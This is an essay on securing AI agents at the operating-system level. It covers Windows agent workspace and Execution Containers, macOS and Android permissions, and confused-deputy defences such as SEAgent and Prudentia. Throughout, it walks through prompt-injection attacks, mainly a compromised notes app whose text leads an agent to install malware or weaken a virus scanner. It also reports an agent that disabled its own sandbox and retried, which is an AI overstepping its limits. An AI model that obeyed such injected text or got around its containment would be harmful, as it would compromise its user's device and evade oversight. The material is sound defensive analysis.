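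Asking users for approval can make an attack on many people riskier for the attacker, even if it doesn't work on everyone. If 2% of users would recognise and report a harmful request, and they acted independently, the chance that none of 100 users reported it would be 0.98^100, or about 13%. Repeated attempts therefore raise the chance that the attack is noticed as well as the chance that it succeeds.

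Prompts probably work best when screening limits them to a small number of serious actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, one of which is harmful, and a classifier has the error rates that Anthropic reported. If the product sent every flagged action to the user, the user would see about 40 harmless requests instead of thousands, and would have an 83% chance of also seeing the harmful one. A user can plausibly read 41 prompts with some care. The harmful action would still have a 17% chance of going ahead without a prompt, and a compromised app that had practised against the classifier could raise that chance.

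## What can the operating system enforce?

An operating system can refuse any action that the agent has no right to perform, without having to work out whether the request is an attack. It can do this even if the model is following the attacker's instructions and the user would have clicked "approve". Windows is a good example of what this kind of enforcement can do on a personal computer, because Microsoft has been adding features for agents to it since 2025.

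### Microsoft's warning and principles

On its support page for the feature that gives Windows agents their own accounts, Microsoft warns that hostile content in a document or an app's interface could lead an agent to install malware. A compromised application controls its own interface, so the warning applies almost exactly to the attack on the notes app's user.

The same page sets out principles for agents on Windows. Agents can be attacked like any other user or program, so Windows must be able to contain what they do. They should keep logs that Windows can check against a tamper-evident record, which shows whether it has been altered. Users should be able to review an agent's plan and watch the agent carry it out. An agent must never have more rights than the user who started it, and its permissions should be granular, specific and limited in time.

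Limiting an agent to its user's rights does little against this attack, because a laptop's owner can usually install software. Specific, time-limited permissions would help much more. An agent asked for a task list would then have no right to install anything, even if its owner could.

The features only partly meet these principles. One of Microsoft's stated goals is for users to approve all requests for their data and all actions. The standard policy in Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) is weaker, since Windows asks for consent the first time an agent requests access to something sensitive. An attacker who controls an app can wait until the user has given that consent.

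### A separate account and desktop

In late 2025, Microsoft began testing agent workspace, a separate Windows account and session for agents that puts the first of these principles into practice. The account has no administrator rights, and the user can keep working while the agent uses its own desktop. Microsoft says this is lighter than running a full virtual machine. The feature is off by default and only an administrator can turn it on, but it then applies to everyone who uses the computer.

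Microsoft also says that the workspace relies on recognised security boundaries, and that it will treat a way to bypass one as a flaw to repair under its usual rules for security fixes. That is a firmer commitment than a vendor makes by calling a feature an extra layer of protection.

Agents in the workspace still need files to work on, so Windows can give them access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the early previews, turning on the feature gave agents read and write access to these folders. Since a preview build described in December 2025, Windows has asked for consent by default, and the user can choose for each agent to always allow access, be asked every time, or refuse. The choice applies to all six folders together, so a user who wants help with one document may also give the agent access to Downloads. Forever Security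 found a malicious instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder.

Apps can also let an attacker into the workspace. By default, an agent there can use any app installed for all users of the computer. If that includes the compromised notes app, the agent may open it on its own desktop and so run the attacker's code inside the workspace. The separate desktop then no longer keeps the app away from the agent's screen. Because a program normally inherits the rights of the account that starts it, the app might also gain access to any folders the user has opened to the agent. Microsoft suggests limiting this by installing apps for particular users or agents, but few people are likely to do that at home.

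### A registry for connectors

Agents can also reach apps through connectors, which Windows now lists in an official On-Device Registry. According to Microsoft, the registry offers an agent only connectors that have a trusted signature, declare the minimum capabilities they need, and run in a contained environment under an agent account. Messages between the agent and a connector pass through a proxy program that checks who is calling, applies permissions and logs each exchange.

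This is safer than running connectors with all the user's rights. A connector that secretly fetches and runs a command, like the one in the *Weighing the Envelope* experiment, could do less damage in a container. The proxy would also give investigators a record of which connector an agent called.

Signatures, the proxy and declared capabilities do much less to protect the agent from malicious text in a connector's reply. If an attacker has taken over the notes app's vendor, the next update may well carry the vendor's genuine signature. The proxy can establish that the notes connector sent a reply, but not which sentences in it came from the attacker. Declared capabilities don't help either, because the connector is supposed to return text.

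Windows comes with a connector for System Settings, and Microsoft's examples of its use are switching to dark mode and troubleshooting. The connector could be safer than letting an agent click through the settings menus. When an agent clicks, Windows receives much the same input as from a person. A connector call specifies the setting, so Windows could block any request that involves the firewall or the malware scanner. Whether the connector is safer in practice depends on which settings Microsoft exposes through it and which of them need the user's consent.

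### Microsoft Execution Containers

Agent workspace suits an agent that works on its own desktop for a while. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) suits coding agents better, because developers run these agents in their own session and expect a quick response. Microsoft previewed the toolkit in June 2026 and made it generally available on 7 October.

An agent's developer writes a policy listing the files, network addresses and parts of the interface that the contained code may use. MXC translates the policy into whatever isolation the operating system provides. Logan Iyer, a Microsoft vice-president quoted in Exame's *A nova era do Windows* (2026), defends this design by arguing that an agent can't be the authority on its own security. In Microsoft's example, an agent that updates a website has to edit the site's code but only needs to read the server's configuration file, so the policy gives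 it read-only access to that file.

This changes the earlier calculation of what an attacker gains. Let C be the set of actions the container's policy allows. The gain becomes

G = (A_agent ∩ C) \ A_app

where ∩ means "in both sets". A narrow policy can make G very small even when the agent's account could do a great deal. The formula holds only if everything the agent does happens inside the container, which often isn't the case.

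MXC has four kinds of container. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes process containers as the lightest, and they also run on macOS and Linux. Session containers exist only on Windows and give the agent a separate account, desktop and clipboard. Linux containers run on Windows through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL). Micro virtual machines, which are still experimental, use the processor's virtualisation support to isolate the riskiest work more strongly.

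None of the four stops the attacker from gaining a foothold, because the notes app becomes malicious long before the agent opens it. They differ in what happens afterward.

| Container | How hostile text can still reach the model | If the model obeys it | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Any file or connection the policy permits | Commands fail outside the permitted files and addresses | Altered files in permitted folders |
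| Session | Shared folders, connectors, and apps opened in the session | Changes stay within the agent's account unless an administrator approves more | Programs in that account, altered shared files |
| Linux | The project files and anything the agent downloads | Installed software stays in the Linux environment | Altered project files |
| Micro virtual machine | Whatever the developer passes in | As above, and escaping is harder | Whatever comes back out |

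### Process containers

A process container restricts the code inside it. On Windows, it uses AppContainer, an existing mechanism for running a program with fewer rights than its user, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. The container blocks the attack when the agent's command tries to change the device. If the policy allows access only to a project folder, an installer can't write to system folders and a script can't edit the agent's settings elsewhere in the user's profile.

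Sandboxing the code that an agent runs does little to protect the agent from programs outside the sandbox. According to Microsoft, a typical coding agent runs in the user's session, while its tool calls and generated code can run in containers. An unsandboxed program under the same account can therefore still edit the agent's files or inject code into its main process.

How much of the agent's work runs in the container also depends on the agent's vendor. GitHub (2026) describes a June preview of sandboxing for GitHub Copilot in which the restrictions applied to shell commands that Copilot started. A hook or connector that starts outside the container would keep the user's full rights, as would a built-in editing tool if it runs in the main process.

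Network rules are harder to get right than file rules. A coding agent usually needs to download packages, so its developer may have to permit a registry such as npm. The malicious function-color package and the malware registered under the name in Clerk's documentation were both on npm, so a list of permitted addresses that included npm would have let both through. The container would still limit what a malicious package could do once it ran, for instance by keeping it away from passwords stored outside the project.

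### Session containers

Session containers also protect the agent from other programs. Microsoft says they separate the agent's desktop, clipboard, interface and input devices from the user's, which reduces the risk of fake windows and injected input. A compromised app in the user's session can't easily draw over the agent's screen or change what the agent is about to click. On a desktop computer, this is the closest thing to a defence against the redirected tap that Qian and colleagues demonstrated on Android.

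The protection has the same gap as agent workspace. If the agent opens the compromised app in its own session, the app can change its window after the agent looks at it but before the agent clicks.

Shared files bypass the separation of desktops and clipboards. If the notes app exports a poisoned file to Documents and the user has allowed the agent to read that folder, the model may still obey the instructions in the file. But the agent acts from an account with few rights, so installing software for the whole computer would need an administrator's approval.

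### Linux containers and virtual machines

A Linux container keeps installed packages and their scripts away from the Windows programs and settings on the same computer, which makes it well suited to the attacks on package managers. If an agent installs a malicious package there, the package's code runs in the container, which the developer can delete.

The project folder is the container's weak point because the developer wants the agent's work back. Even if the container works as designed, a compromised package could add a line to a build script that the developer might later run in their own session. It could also leave an instruction file for the next agent that opens the project.

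Micro virtual machines have the same problem with returned files. They are meant to stop a different threat, code that escapes the sandbox through a flaw in the operating system. Microsoft cites research on language models that escape from sandboxes as one reason for developing them. According to the documentation figures given in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes on the project, one version takes about 100 milliseconds to start and uses about 100 MB of memory. That is fast and small enough that a developer could plausibly use a new one for each risky command.

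Companies can separate the agent from the laptop completely by running it on a Cloud PC, a Windows computer in Microsoft's data centres. Any malware the agent installs is then on a machine the company can delete, but any accounts the agent has signed in to would still be exposed.

### Enforcing, learning and permissive modes

According to Clubic, MXC has three modes for handling operations that the policy doesn't allow. Enforcement mode blocks them. Learning mode also blocks them and writes each refusal to a report. Permissive mode records them but lets them go ahead, so the container itself provides no protection against them, though other Windows protections still apply. The reports are available only for process containers on Windows.

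Developers need the last two modes because it is hard to predict what an agent will have to open, and a policy that is too tight stops the agent in the middle of its work. But an attacker can exploit the process of loosening the policy. If a compromised app influences the agent during a learning run, the attacker's folder or server will appear in the report among the agent's requests, and a hurried developer might add it to the policy. The notes on MXC describe an audit option that turns the sandbox off for a run and builds a policy from what the program accessed. Microsoft tells developers never to use this option on untrusted code.

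MXC's protection also depends on where its policy comes from. Clubic reports that an agent can't change its own rights, which should prevent a repeat of the Cursor case, where the agent disabled its sandbox and tried again. But MXC enforces the policy it receives when the container starts, and an Origin analysis of the June code describes it purely as an execution layer that reads a configuration and applies it. If an agent's software builds that configuration from a file the agent can edit, hostile text in one session could get the agent to loosen the restrictions on the next.

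### Does a container count as a security boundary?

In June, Microsoft warned in the project's code repository that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and admitted that some of the generated policies were too permissive. On Windows, the preview couldn't yet exclude particular paths from a permitted folder or filter traffic by host.

The position since October is less clear. According to the notes on MXC, Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the stable release. Documentation from that month says that process containers on Windows now enforce excluded paths. But according to the notes, no isolation mechanism changed when the warning was removed, and GitHub still describes Copilot's local sandbox as a lighter form of isolation. The notes recommend treating MXC, at least for now, as protection against accidents rather than as a boundary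 against a determined attacker.

That seems about right for process containers. Microsoft has committed to repairing every escape from agent workspace, but removing a warning doesn't commit it to doing the same for process containers. The case for session containers is stronger, because they depend on separate accounts and sessions, which Windows used to separate users long before AI agents existed. Even a sound mechanism can't block harmful actions that its policy permits.

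A process container may also give stronger protection on some computers than on others, even with the same policy file. Origin found that MXC chooses between two underlying mechanisms when it runs, with three tiers of protection, and that the newer mechanism wasn't yet stable in June. On macOS, according to the notes, MXC can't allow or deny traffic by hostname or address, so a developer has to route it through a proxy and filter it there.

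Some programmers on Hacker News liked that the release uses one policy format for three operating systems, while others doubted that its code was written carefully enough to rely on. One claimed to have escaped from the sandbox but gave no evidence when asked, so this is weak evidence of a flaw.

### Which agents use containers, and what is missing

Windows doesn't put every agent in a container. According to Clubic, protection depends on whether the agent's developer has added MXC support and which tasks run in the container. In October, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw, Replit and LM Studio were among the products that supported MXC, and Anthropic planned to add it to Claude Code.

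A product can support the container without turning it on by default. In June, GitHub Copilot users had to run a command to enable local sandboxing for that session. Connectors in the Windows registry are contained by default. Codex's sandbox is also on by default, but although Microsoft lists Codex as a supported product, the notes on MXC found no confirmation in the code or documentation that the sandbox uses MXC on Windows.

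Many of the features for managing agents arrived after the containers, or haven't arrived yet.

| Feature | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Process, session and Linux containers | Generally available since 7 October |
| Micro virtual machines | Experimental |
| Container policies set by a company's administrators | Rolling out for supported agents in November |
| Blocking company data on devices with unapproved agents | Public preview in November |
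| Telling an agent's actions from its user's through Entra | Planned |
| Defender monitoring of Linux containers | Private preview in June |

The administrators' policies matter most for this attack. Companies set them through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing devices, and they apply regardless of the permissions the agent's developer chose. Even an agent that can edit its own configuration couldn't loosen them. Microsoft (2026) said in November that the policies would cover containers' access to files and networks, and that it was still extending them to more agents. *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, a summary for administrators (Burgerhout, 2026), describes Intune's controls on local agents as still in preview.

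Entra, Microsoft's identity service, is supposed to record whether a person or an agent took each action. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft had left this for later, and Microsoft still described it in the future tense in November. The Linux container monitoring that Microsoft (2026) announced in June is for Defender for Endpoint, its security product for organisations.

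People who run an agent on their own laptop get little protection from these controls. They have no separate administrator, so they depend on the agent's vendor to use a container, write a narrow policy and leave enforcement on.

### How macOS and Android compare

Apple and Google control agents mainly through the permissions they already had for other software. On a Mac, an agent needs the owner to grant it accessibility access before it can click and type in other apps, and a separate permission to record the screen. macOS also asks for approval before one app sends scripted commands to another, separately for each pair of apps. A notes app without these permissions can't operate the Mac's other programs itself, so an attacker who compromises it might try to use an agent that can.

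An agent given Accessibility access to fill in a spreadsheet can also click in a web browser or an installer. Commands that a coding agent runs from the Terminal app generally use the permissions the owner gave to Terminal. The agent may therefore have access to the whole disk because the owner once granted it to Terminal for a backup and forgot.

System Integrity Protection prevents even programs with administrator rights from altering protected parts of macOS. This limits the damage, but installing an ordinary app doesn't require changing those parts. An agent's commands can run in a process container on the Mac too, with the weaker network rules already described.

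Android has stronger protection to begin with because it isolates every app. An agent that runs as an ordinary app usually must become an accessibility service to operate other apps. Once the owner allows this, the agent can press most of the buttons the owner can. App developers can mark sensitive parts of an app so that only services declared as accessibility tools can read or use them. This helps if the developer has marked those parts and the agent hasn't declared itself an accessibility tool.

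On Android, an app can install other apps from outside a store only if the owner has granted that app a separate permission to do so. This stops the notes app from quietly installing something itself. It protects less against an agent that can open the settings page and grant the permission, or tap "install" in the official store, as the agents in Qian and colleagues' tests could.

Google Play's rules also forbid apps from using accessibility services to change settings without the user's permission. Google can remove an app that breaks this rule, but the phone doesn't check whether a particular tap reflects what the user wanted. Agents that control the phone from a PC through the Android Debug Bridge avoid most of these limits, because that connection can install apps and grant many permissions directly. People who don't develop software are safest leaving the Debug Bridge off.

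With these permissions alone, neither system isolates an agent as well as a Windows session container, which gives the agent a separate desktop. Once an agent is allowed to control other apps, it can control nearly all of them.

### The notes app with and without a container

In the notes-app example, assume that the model believes the passage added to the meeting notes and tries to install the extra component.

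Without containment, the agent downloads and installs the component using the agent's own rights. If the component installs only for the current user, Windows may not ask for administrator approval. The component can then start whenever the user signs in and read whatever the user can read. On a home computer, an agent with administrator rights could probably also add a scanner exclusion, despite tamper protection.

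Now suppose that the agent's commands run in a process container. Its policy lets them read the exported notes and write to one folder for task lists, but blocks network connections. The model reads the same passage and makes the same mistake, but the download fails. If the notes app had hidden the component in the export folder, the agent could perhaps start it, but the component would run inside the container and could reach only the notes and the task lists. It couldn't change the scanner or arrange to start again at the next sign-in.

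A wider policy would quickly weaken this protection. If the agent had general internet access, it could download the component, and if it could write to the whole user profile, it might install the component there. In permissive mode, the result would be almost the same as with no container, except that the developer would have a record of what happened.

In a session container, the agent works from its own account. The component might run there and remain until someone cleans out or deletes the account, and it could read any folder the user had shared. It couldn't see the user's desktop or record what they type. Installing anything for the whole computer, or adding an exclusion to the scanner, would need administrator rights that the agent's account doesn't have.

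The attacker can still use the task list, which the agent has permission to write and the user will read. The passage could include an instruction to add a reminder to install the component before the next meeting. If the user follows the reminder, the installer runs in the user's own session, where the container's rules don't apply.

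## How should trust be divided between apps, agents and the operating system?

A container's policy stays the same whatever the agent has just read. If the policy permits installing software, the agent can install a program whether its user asked for it or the notes app inserted the request into some meeting notes. To distinguish these cases, the system needs a rule about whose authority the agent is using.

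Designers have three main options. They can treat the agent as the user, with the user's full authority, treat it as a separate party with fixed, smaller authority, or reduce its authority depending on whose content influenced the action. The third option comes closest to solving the confused deputy problem, but it is the hardest to build.

### Letting the agent count as the user

An agent with all its user's rights can do any job the user could, and apps don't have to change to work with it. It is also clear who is responsible. A US appeals court reasoned similarly in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon's site. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the Ninth Circuit found on 4 August 2026 that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court described the agent as "a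 tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling covers only two computer-access laws and an agent that worked through the user's own browser. It also doesn't help with the notes app, because the user may not have wanted an installation that the law attributes to them.

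This arrangement puts all of the user's authority at risk in every task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that signs in to GitHub with an older, broad type of access token. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in any repository the user can access. Even if the user only wants a summary of one bug report, hostile text in that report could cause the agent to change unrelated projects.

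### Giving the agent fixed, smaller authority

Industry guidance cited in the same paper recommends that each agent have its own identity and a specific scope. Windows agent accounts and containers work this way. Their limits hold even if nobody recognises an attack, and an administrator can inspect them in advance. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* similarly proposes that skills declare the permissions they need, so that the agent's software could enforce them at every tool call. Few agents offer such fine control today. IronClaw, one of the agents examined in the paper, has only four permissions for sandboxed tools.

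A list of permitted tools isn't enough by itself. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three control which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with the values the model has filled in, is allowed. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a call that changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. The call went through because the account number had the right format.

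Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares each call with a policy that a person wrote and the model can't edit. It refused the payout change because the new account wasn't on the approved list. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, though an earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number". An attacking model that learned from each refusal failed in all 29 of its unauthorised attempts.

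A similar check on installations could permit only approved packages. But suppose a company approves a remote-control program for its support staff. The notes app could get the agent to install that program, and the check would allow it because the list covers what the agent may install, not who asked. Someone also has to set the limits before knowing what the user will need. Limits that are too tight keep the agent from finishing ordinary work, while loose ones still let the app use whatever permissions the agent has left.

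### Android's shared-authority rule

Felt, Wang and colleagues studied the same problem in ordinary Android apps in *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011). Permission re-delegation happens when an app with a permission performs a privileged task for an app without it. Of the 872 apps they surveyed, 320 (37%) had permissions and offered services that any other app could call. They built working attacks on five of the 16 apps that came with Android. The Settings app, for example, switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when it received certain messages. Its developers had assumed that only its own buttons would send those messages, but any app could.

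Felt and colleagues proposed that the operating system reduce an app's permissions whenever it receives a message from a less privileged one. If a requester R sends a message to a deputy D at time t, the deputy keeps only the permissions that both of them had:

P_t(D) = P_{t−1}(D) ∩ P_{t−1}(R)

The reduction applies along a chain of requests, so if one app asks a second app to ask a third, the third keeps only the permissions that all three have. The researchers added this rule to Android 2.2, and it stopped every attack they had found.

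For the notes app, suppose the permissions are

P(agent) = {notes, network, calendar, install software, change scanner}

P(app) = {notes, network}

P(agent) ∩ P(app) = {notes, network}

Once the app has influenced the agent, the agent can no longer install the extra component or add a scanner exclusion. In the earlier formula for the attacker's gain, the app's own authority takes the place of the container's policy:

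G = (A_agent ∩ A_app) \ A_app = ∅

The app gains no new permissions by going through the agent, no matter how badly the agent misunderstands the situation.

The rule also blocks legitimate tasks. If the user asks the agent to copy deadlines from the meeting notes into the calendar, the agent loses access to the calendar as soon as it reads the notes, because the notes app doesn't have calendar access, even though the user and the agent both do.

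A more basic problem is that the 2011 rule, as originally written, would not stop the notes-app attack. Under that rule, a deputy loses permissions when another app requests something from it, but not when it requests something from another app and gets a reply. An agent that fetches meeting notes is receiving a reply, so it would keep its permissions. The rule would cover an app that starts the agent with its own prompt.

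Felt and colleagues exempted replies from their rule to keep apps working. For example, the app Beer Cloud asked a separate barcode scanner to identify a beer, then used the phone's location to find bars that served it. The scanner had no location permission, so if its reply had reduced Beer Cloud's permissions, the search would have failed. The researchers knew that a malicious reply could cause harm but considered such attacks uncommon. Replies are one of the main ways hostile text reaches AI agents, so the rule has to cover them, even though tasks like the calendar request then work less well.

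Two features of the Android design could reduce this drawback. The system could ask the user to restore a permission for one action, with a prompt that names both the app and the agent, such as "Allow Notes, through your agent, to install software?" This is much more informative than a prompt that names only the agent. The researchers proposed such prompts but didn't build them for Android. Their system also started a fresh copy of the deputy for most requests, so the user's own copy kept its permissions. An agent could likewise start a new session for each task, as long as it didn't carry the app's text between sessions in its memory.

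The rule also depends on apps having separate permissions. If an unsandboxed desktop program already has all the user's rights, the rule removes none of the agent's permissions. Nor does it protect data the agent already has. An agent that read the user's email before opening the notes could still send the email to an attacker, because both it and the app have network access. Felt and colleagues treated such leaks as a separate problem.

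### Handing over one right at a time

Hardy's favoured remedy was capabilities, which let the user give the agent one specific right instead of general authority. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that the holder of a capability can make a weaker version to pass on, but never a stronger one.

For the calendar task, the system could issue one capability for reading last week's notes and another for adding events to the user's work calendar. The agent reads the attacker's passage and treats it as genuine, but it can't install anything because it has no capability to do so. It can still add the deadlines to the calendar.

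The hard part is deciding which capabilities a request needs, because people say things like "sort out my laptop", which could involve almost any setting. If the agent's model chooses its own rights after reading the notes, the attacker can influence the choice. Mellafe Zuvic calls such a design circular. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly holds that context can inform a decision about access but cannot itself grant authority. The system should therefore issue capabilities based on the user's request, before the agent opens the app. If the task turns out to need more, the system should ask the user.

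Felt and colleagues decided against capabilities for Android because a badly written deputy could use its own rights instead of its requester's. An agent that received narrow capabilities but kept its general authority would have the same problem. Even in a well-designed system, the attacker could misuse the rights that the task requires, for instance by putting a false deadline in the calendar.

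### Mandatory rules for what may influence what

Under mandatory access control, a central set of rules determines what programs may do, and the programs can't override it. In January 2026, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* presented SEAgent, a framework that applies such rules to the paths by which information reaches an agent's tools.

In the paper's main example, someone installs a web browser app that includes its own search agent. The agent has hidden instructions to request that the front door be unlocked before each search. It can't operate the lock, but the system broadcasts its request to every other agent, including the one that controls the smart lock. The lock agent unlocks the door because it was built on the assumption that other agents on the same system would send only legitimate requests. An attacker could get the same result by planting the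 instruction in a web page that an uncompromised search agent reads.

SEAgent keeps a graph of each round of work, with an arrow for every message, tool call and result. It labels agents as trusted or unverified. It labels tools by what they act on, whether they read, write or execute, how sensitive the action is, and whether their results might be hostile or private. Each policy then describes a path through the graph that SEAgent should allow, block or refer to the user. The policy that protects the lock blocks

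unverified agent → any intermediate step → tool with more than low sensitivity

SEAgent finds a path from the browser's agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool and refuses the call before the door can open. In another example, a text message contains instructions for an agent that manages the phone's settings to uninstall Slack, and SEAgent blocks the removal. Both examples are case studies, because the researchers found no large benchmark for attacks between agents.

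SEAgent was tested on benchmarks for hostile text in tool results and stored documents. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.82% against an earlier defence called IsolateGPT, and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack on an extended version of InjecAgent, where poisoned documents had succeeded against the unprotected agent in about 50% to 80% of cases.

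The penalty depended on the kind of task and on whether SEAgent used its memory component, which controls what the agent may carry over from earlier rounds.

| Measure | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tool calls, one tool, memory off | 70.33% | 74.73% |
| Correct tool calls, two tools, memory off | 79.27% | 71.34% |
| Correct tool calls, three or more tools, memory off | 63.43% | 67.91% |
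| Correct tool calls, two tools, memory on | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| Correct tool calls, all tasks, memory on | 72.97% | 68.29% |
| Average time, one tool, memory on | 1.83 seconds | 5.79 seconds |

With memory on, the overall difference is modest, according to the paper, but the drop for tasks with two tools is large. In separate tests with several agents, SEAgent used 32% to 39% fewer tokens than the baseline. Those tests ran without labels or policies, so they don't show how much legitimate work the rules would have blocked.

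The perfect security results assume that every label is correct. The researchers had a model label the tools and checked its labels by hand. On 80 tools, the model and the human annotators agreed closely overall (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less closely on sensitivity (0.77), which several of the policies depend on.

Labelling a source as trusted can prevent false alarms but also make attacks easier. SEAgent twice stopped harmless tasks because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before using a sensitive tool. The paper suggests labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent these false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then plant instructions in an article to get the agent to use the same tools.

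The policies in the paper might also miss the notes app. The policy against hostile tool results applies to unfiltered content from external services, and a tool that reads notes stored on the laptop would probably be labelled "local". SEAgent allows anything that no policy forbids, so the installation would go ahead. An administrator could add a policy for this case, but would have to anticipate it. When SEAgent asks the user, they can choose to always allow that pattern. Someone who chose this after a genuine installation would also allow an attacker's installation that followed the same pattern.

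### Why influence is hard to trace inside a model

In the smart-lock case, the influence is easy to trace because the agents send each other separate messages. A single model mixes all its sources in one context, so there are no such messages to follow.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes three ways that tracing an agent's action back to hostile text can fail. A model can paraphrase the text, so a search for the original words finds nothing. The text can also change which tool the agent picks without appearing in the tool call. And an agent can save something in one session and act on it days later, after the record of its source has been lost.

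One safe response is to assume that everything in the context influenced everything that came out. If T stands for trusted data and U for untrusted data, the rule for combining them is

T ⊔ U = U

where ⊔ gives the label of the mixture. A single untrusted sentence makes the whole context untrusted. This can't miss an influence as long as the labels are right, but the agent soon loses the right to do much. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, strict defences of this general kind have cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

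The alternative is to estimate which text influenced the agent's action. Cai and colleagues' tool, NeuroTaint, can replace a suspicious passage with neutral text and check whether the agent would still have taken the same action. In the researchers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it found 93.5% of the real influences, and 92.1% of the influences it reported were real. NeuroTaint examines an agent's records after the work has finished, so it could help an investigator find out why an agent installed something, but it couldn't have prevented the installation.

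### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Designers can avoid much of the tracing problem by splitting the agent in two. One model plans the work and calls the tools, but never receives untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text and can't call tools. Software stores the quarantined model's untrusted results under labels such as "deadline 1", and the planner can pass a labelled item to a tool without reading it.

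In the calendar task, the quarantined model extracts the dates from the notes and the planner sends them to the calendar. The passage about an extra component never reaches the model that could install it. The agent can still use the calendar because that step came from the user's request alone.

Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that plans with these restrictions in mind. They measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete without asking a person to approve anything. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of the tasks this way. Labels and automatic checks raised this to 35.5%, hiding untrusted text from the planner raised it to 50.1%, and Prudentia reached 59.1%. These results strongly support tracking influence, which lets the system reserve approval prompts for actions that might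 be the attacker's.

On WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, hostile posts diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. However, the user's tasks were to comment or upvote, which Prudentia could do without reading the hostile text.

Some tasks depend on what the text contains. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list in the notes, the planner has to read the list. Prudentia can then ask the user to endorse the whole text once, instead of approving each action. This saves nine prompts on a harmless list of ten jobs, but if an attacker has hidden an instruction in the note and the user overlooks it, the endorsement would mark that instruction as trusted too. The user should probably have to approve an installation separately, even after endorsing the text.

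The attacker can also supply a false value for an action the user requested. The SEAgent paper shows this with CaMeL, another system that separates planning from reading. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. The attacker's text supplied a different ID, and the agent gave the wrong person access. CaMeL had protected the sequence of steps but not the value that determined who got in. The same could happen if a user asked an agent to install "the program mentioned in the notes".

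It isn't always necessary to ban the quarantined model from using tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a helper agent keep using tools after it reads untrusted data, but restricts which calls it can make from then on. This is close to the Android rule, except that the restriction applies only to the part of the agent that read the data.

### What each arrangement asks of developers

| | Agent counts as the user | Agent has fixed authority | Authority shrinks with influence |
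|---|---|---|---|
| App developers | Little beyond protecting their own apps | Offer narrow functions that an administrator can permit or refuse | Also mark which content came from outsiders |
| Agent makers | Make the model resist attacks and ask before risky actions | Work within the limits and check the values in each call | Keep untrusted text apart and record what influenced each action |
| Operating-system vendors | Enforce the user's permissions | Provide agent accounts, containers and protected policies | Track which apps an agent has read from and reduce its rights |

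If the operating system treats the agent as the user, preventing misuse depends mostly on the agent's maker and its model. The model is a poor main defence because an attacker can fool it. Giving the agent fixed authority moves much of this work to the operating system. Reducing the agent's authority as it comes under outside influence requires apps, the agent and the operating system to cooperate, and a mistake by any of them can weaken the protection.

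Felt and colleagues argued that an operating system shouldn't rely on the deputy's developers for security, since those developers aren't harmed when their app misuses a permission. Agent makers have a stronger incentive to prevent misuse, because customers may blame them for an infection. But a user can run agents from several companies, and an attacker may need only the most careless company's agent. The operating system should therefore set the minimum protection. It can't monitor what happens inside the model, but it can record every app, file and connector that the agent opened during a task. By treating all of them as having influenced the agent, it can apply a crude version of the shared-authority rule without the agent maker's help. It could then restore some permissions to an agent that reliably keeps untrusted text separate.

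App developers can make this record more useful. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* describes a system for Android 16 and later that lets apps offer selected functions to agents. Only callers with a particular permission can find and run these functions. A notes app could offer a function that returns one note, which gives Android a much clearer request to check than a series of taps. The app's developer controls what the functions do, and Android Developers' *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* contrasts this with Computer Control, a feature where the phone maker's preloaded assistant is in control. The text in the note may still be untrustworthy under either arrangement.

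### Who should decide on installation and security settings

An agent can reasonably propose an installation, but the owner should decide on a personal device, and the administrator on a managed one. The operating system should ask for approval on a screen that neither the agent nor any app can draw on or click. The prompt should give the details of the program and list the apps whose content the agent had read. The notes app should have no part in the decision or in the wording of the prompt.

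Programmers would find it intolerable to approve every package an agent installs. The agent could install packages freely inside a disposable container, where the owner has already accepted that anything might go wrong, but have to ask before installing something on the device itself. Most other people install software rarely enough to tolerate a prompt each time.

Security settings need a stricter rule, because weakening one can make later attacks easier. An agent could be allowed to turn protections on. But the owner or an administrator should have to confirm any change that reduces protection, including a scanner exclusion or a wider permission for an app, on the same protected screen. The agent shouldn't be able to save that approval for future use. This would slow some troubleshooting, such as when a firewall is blocking a program the user needs.

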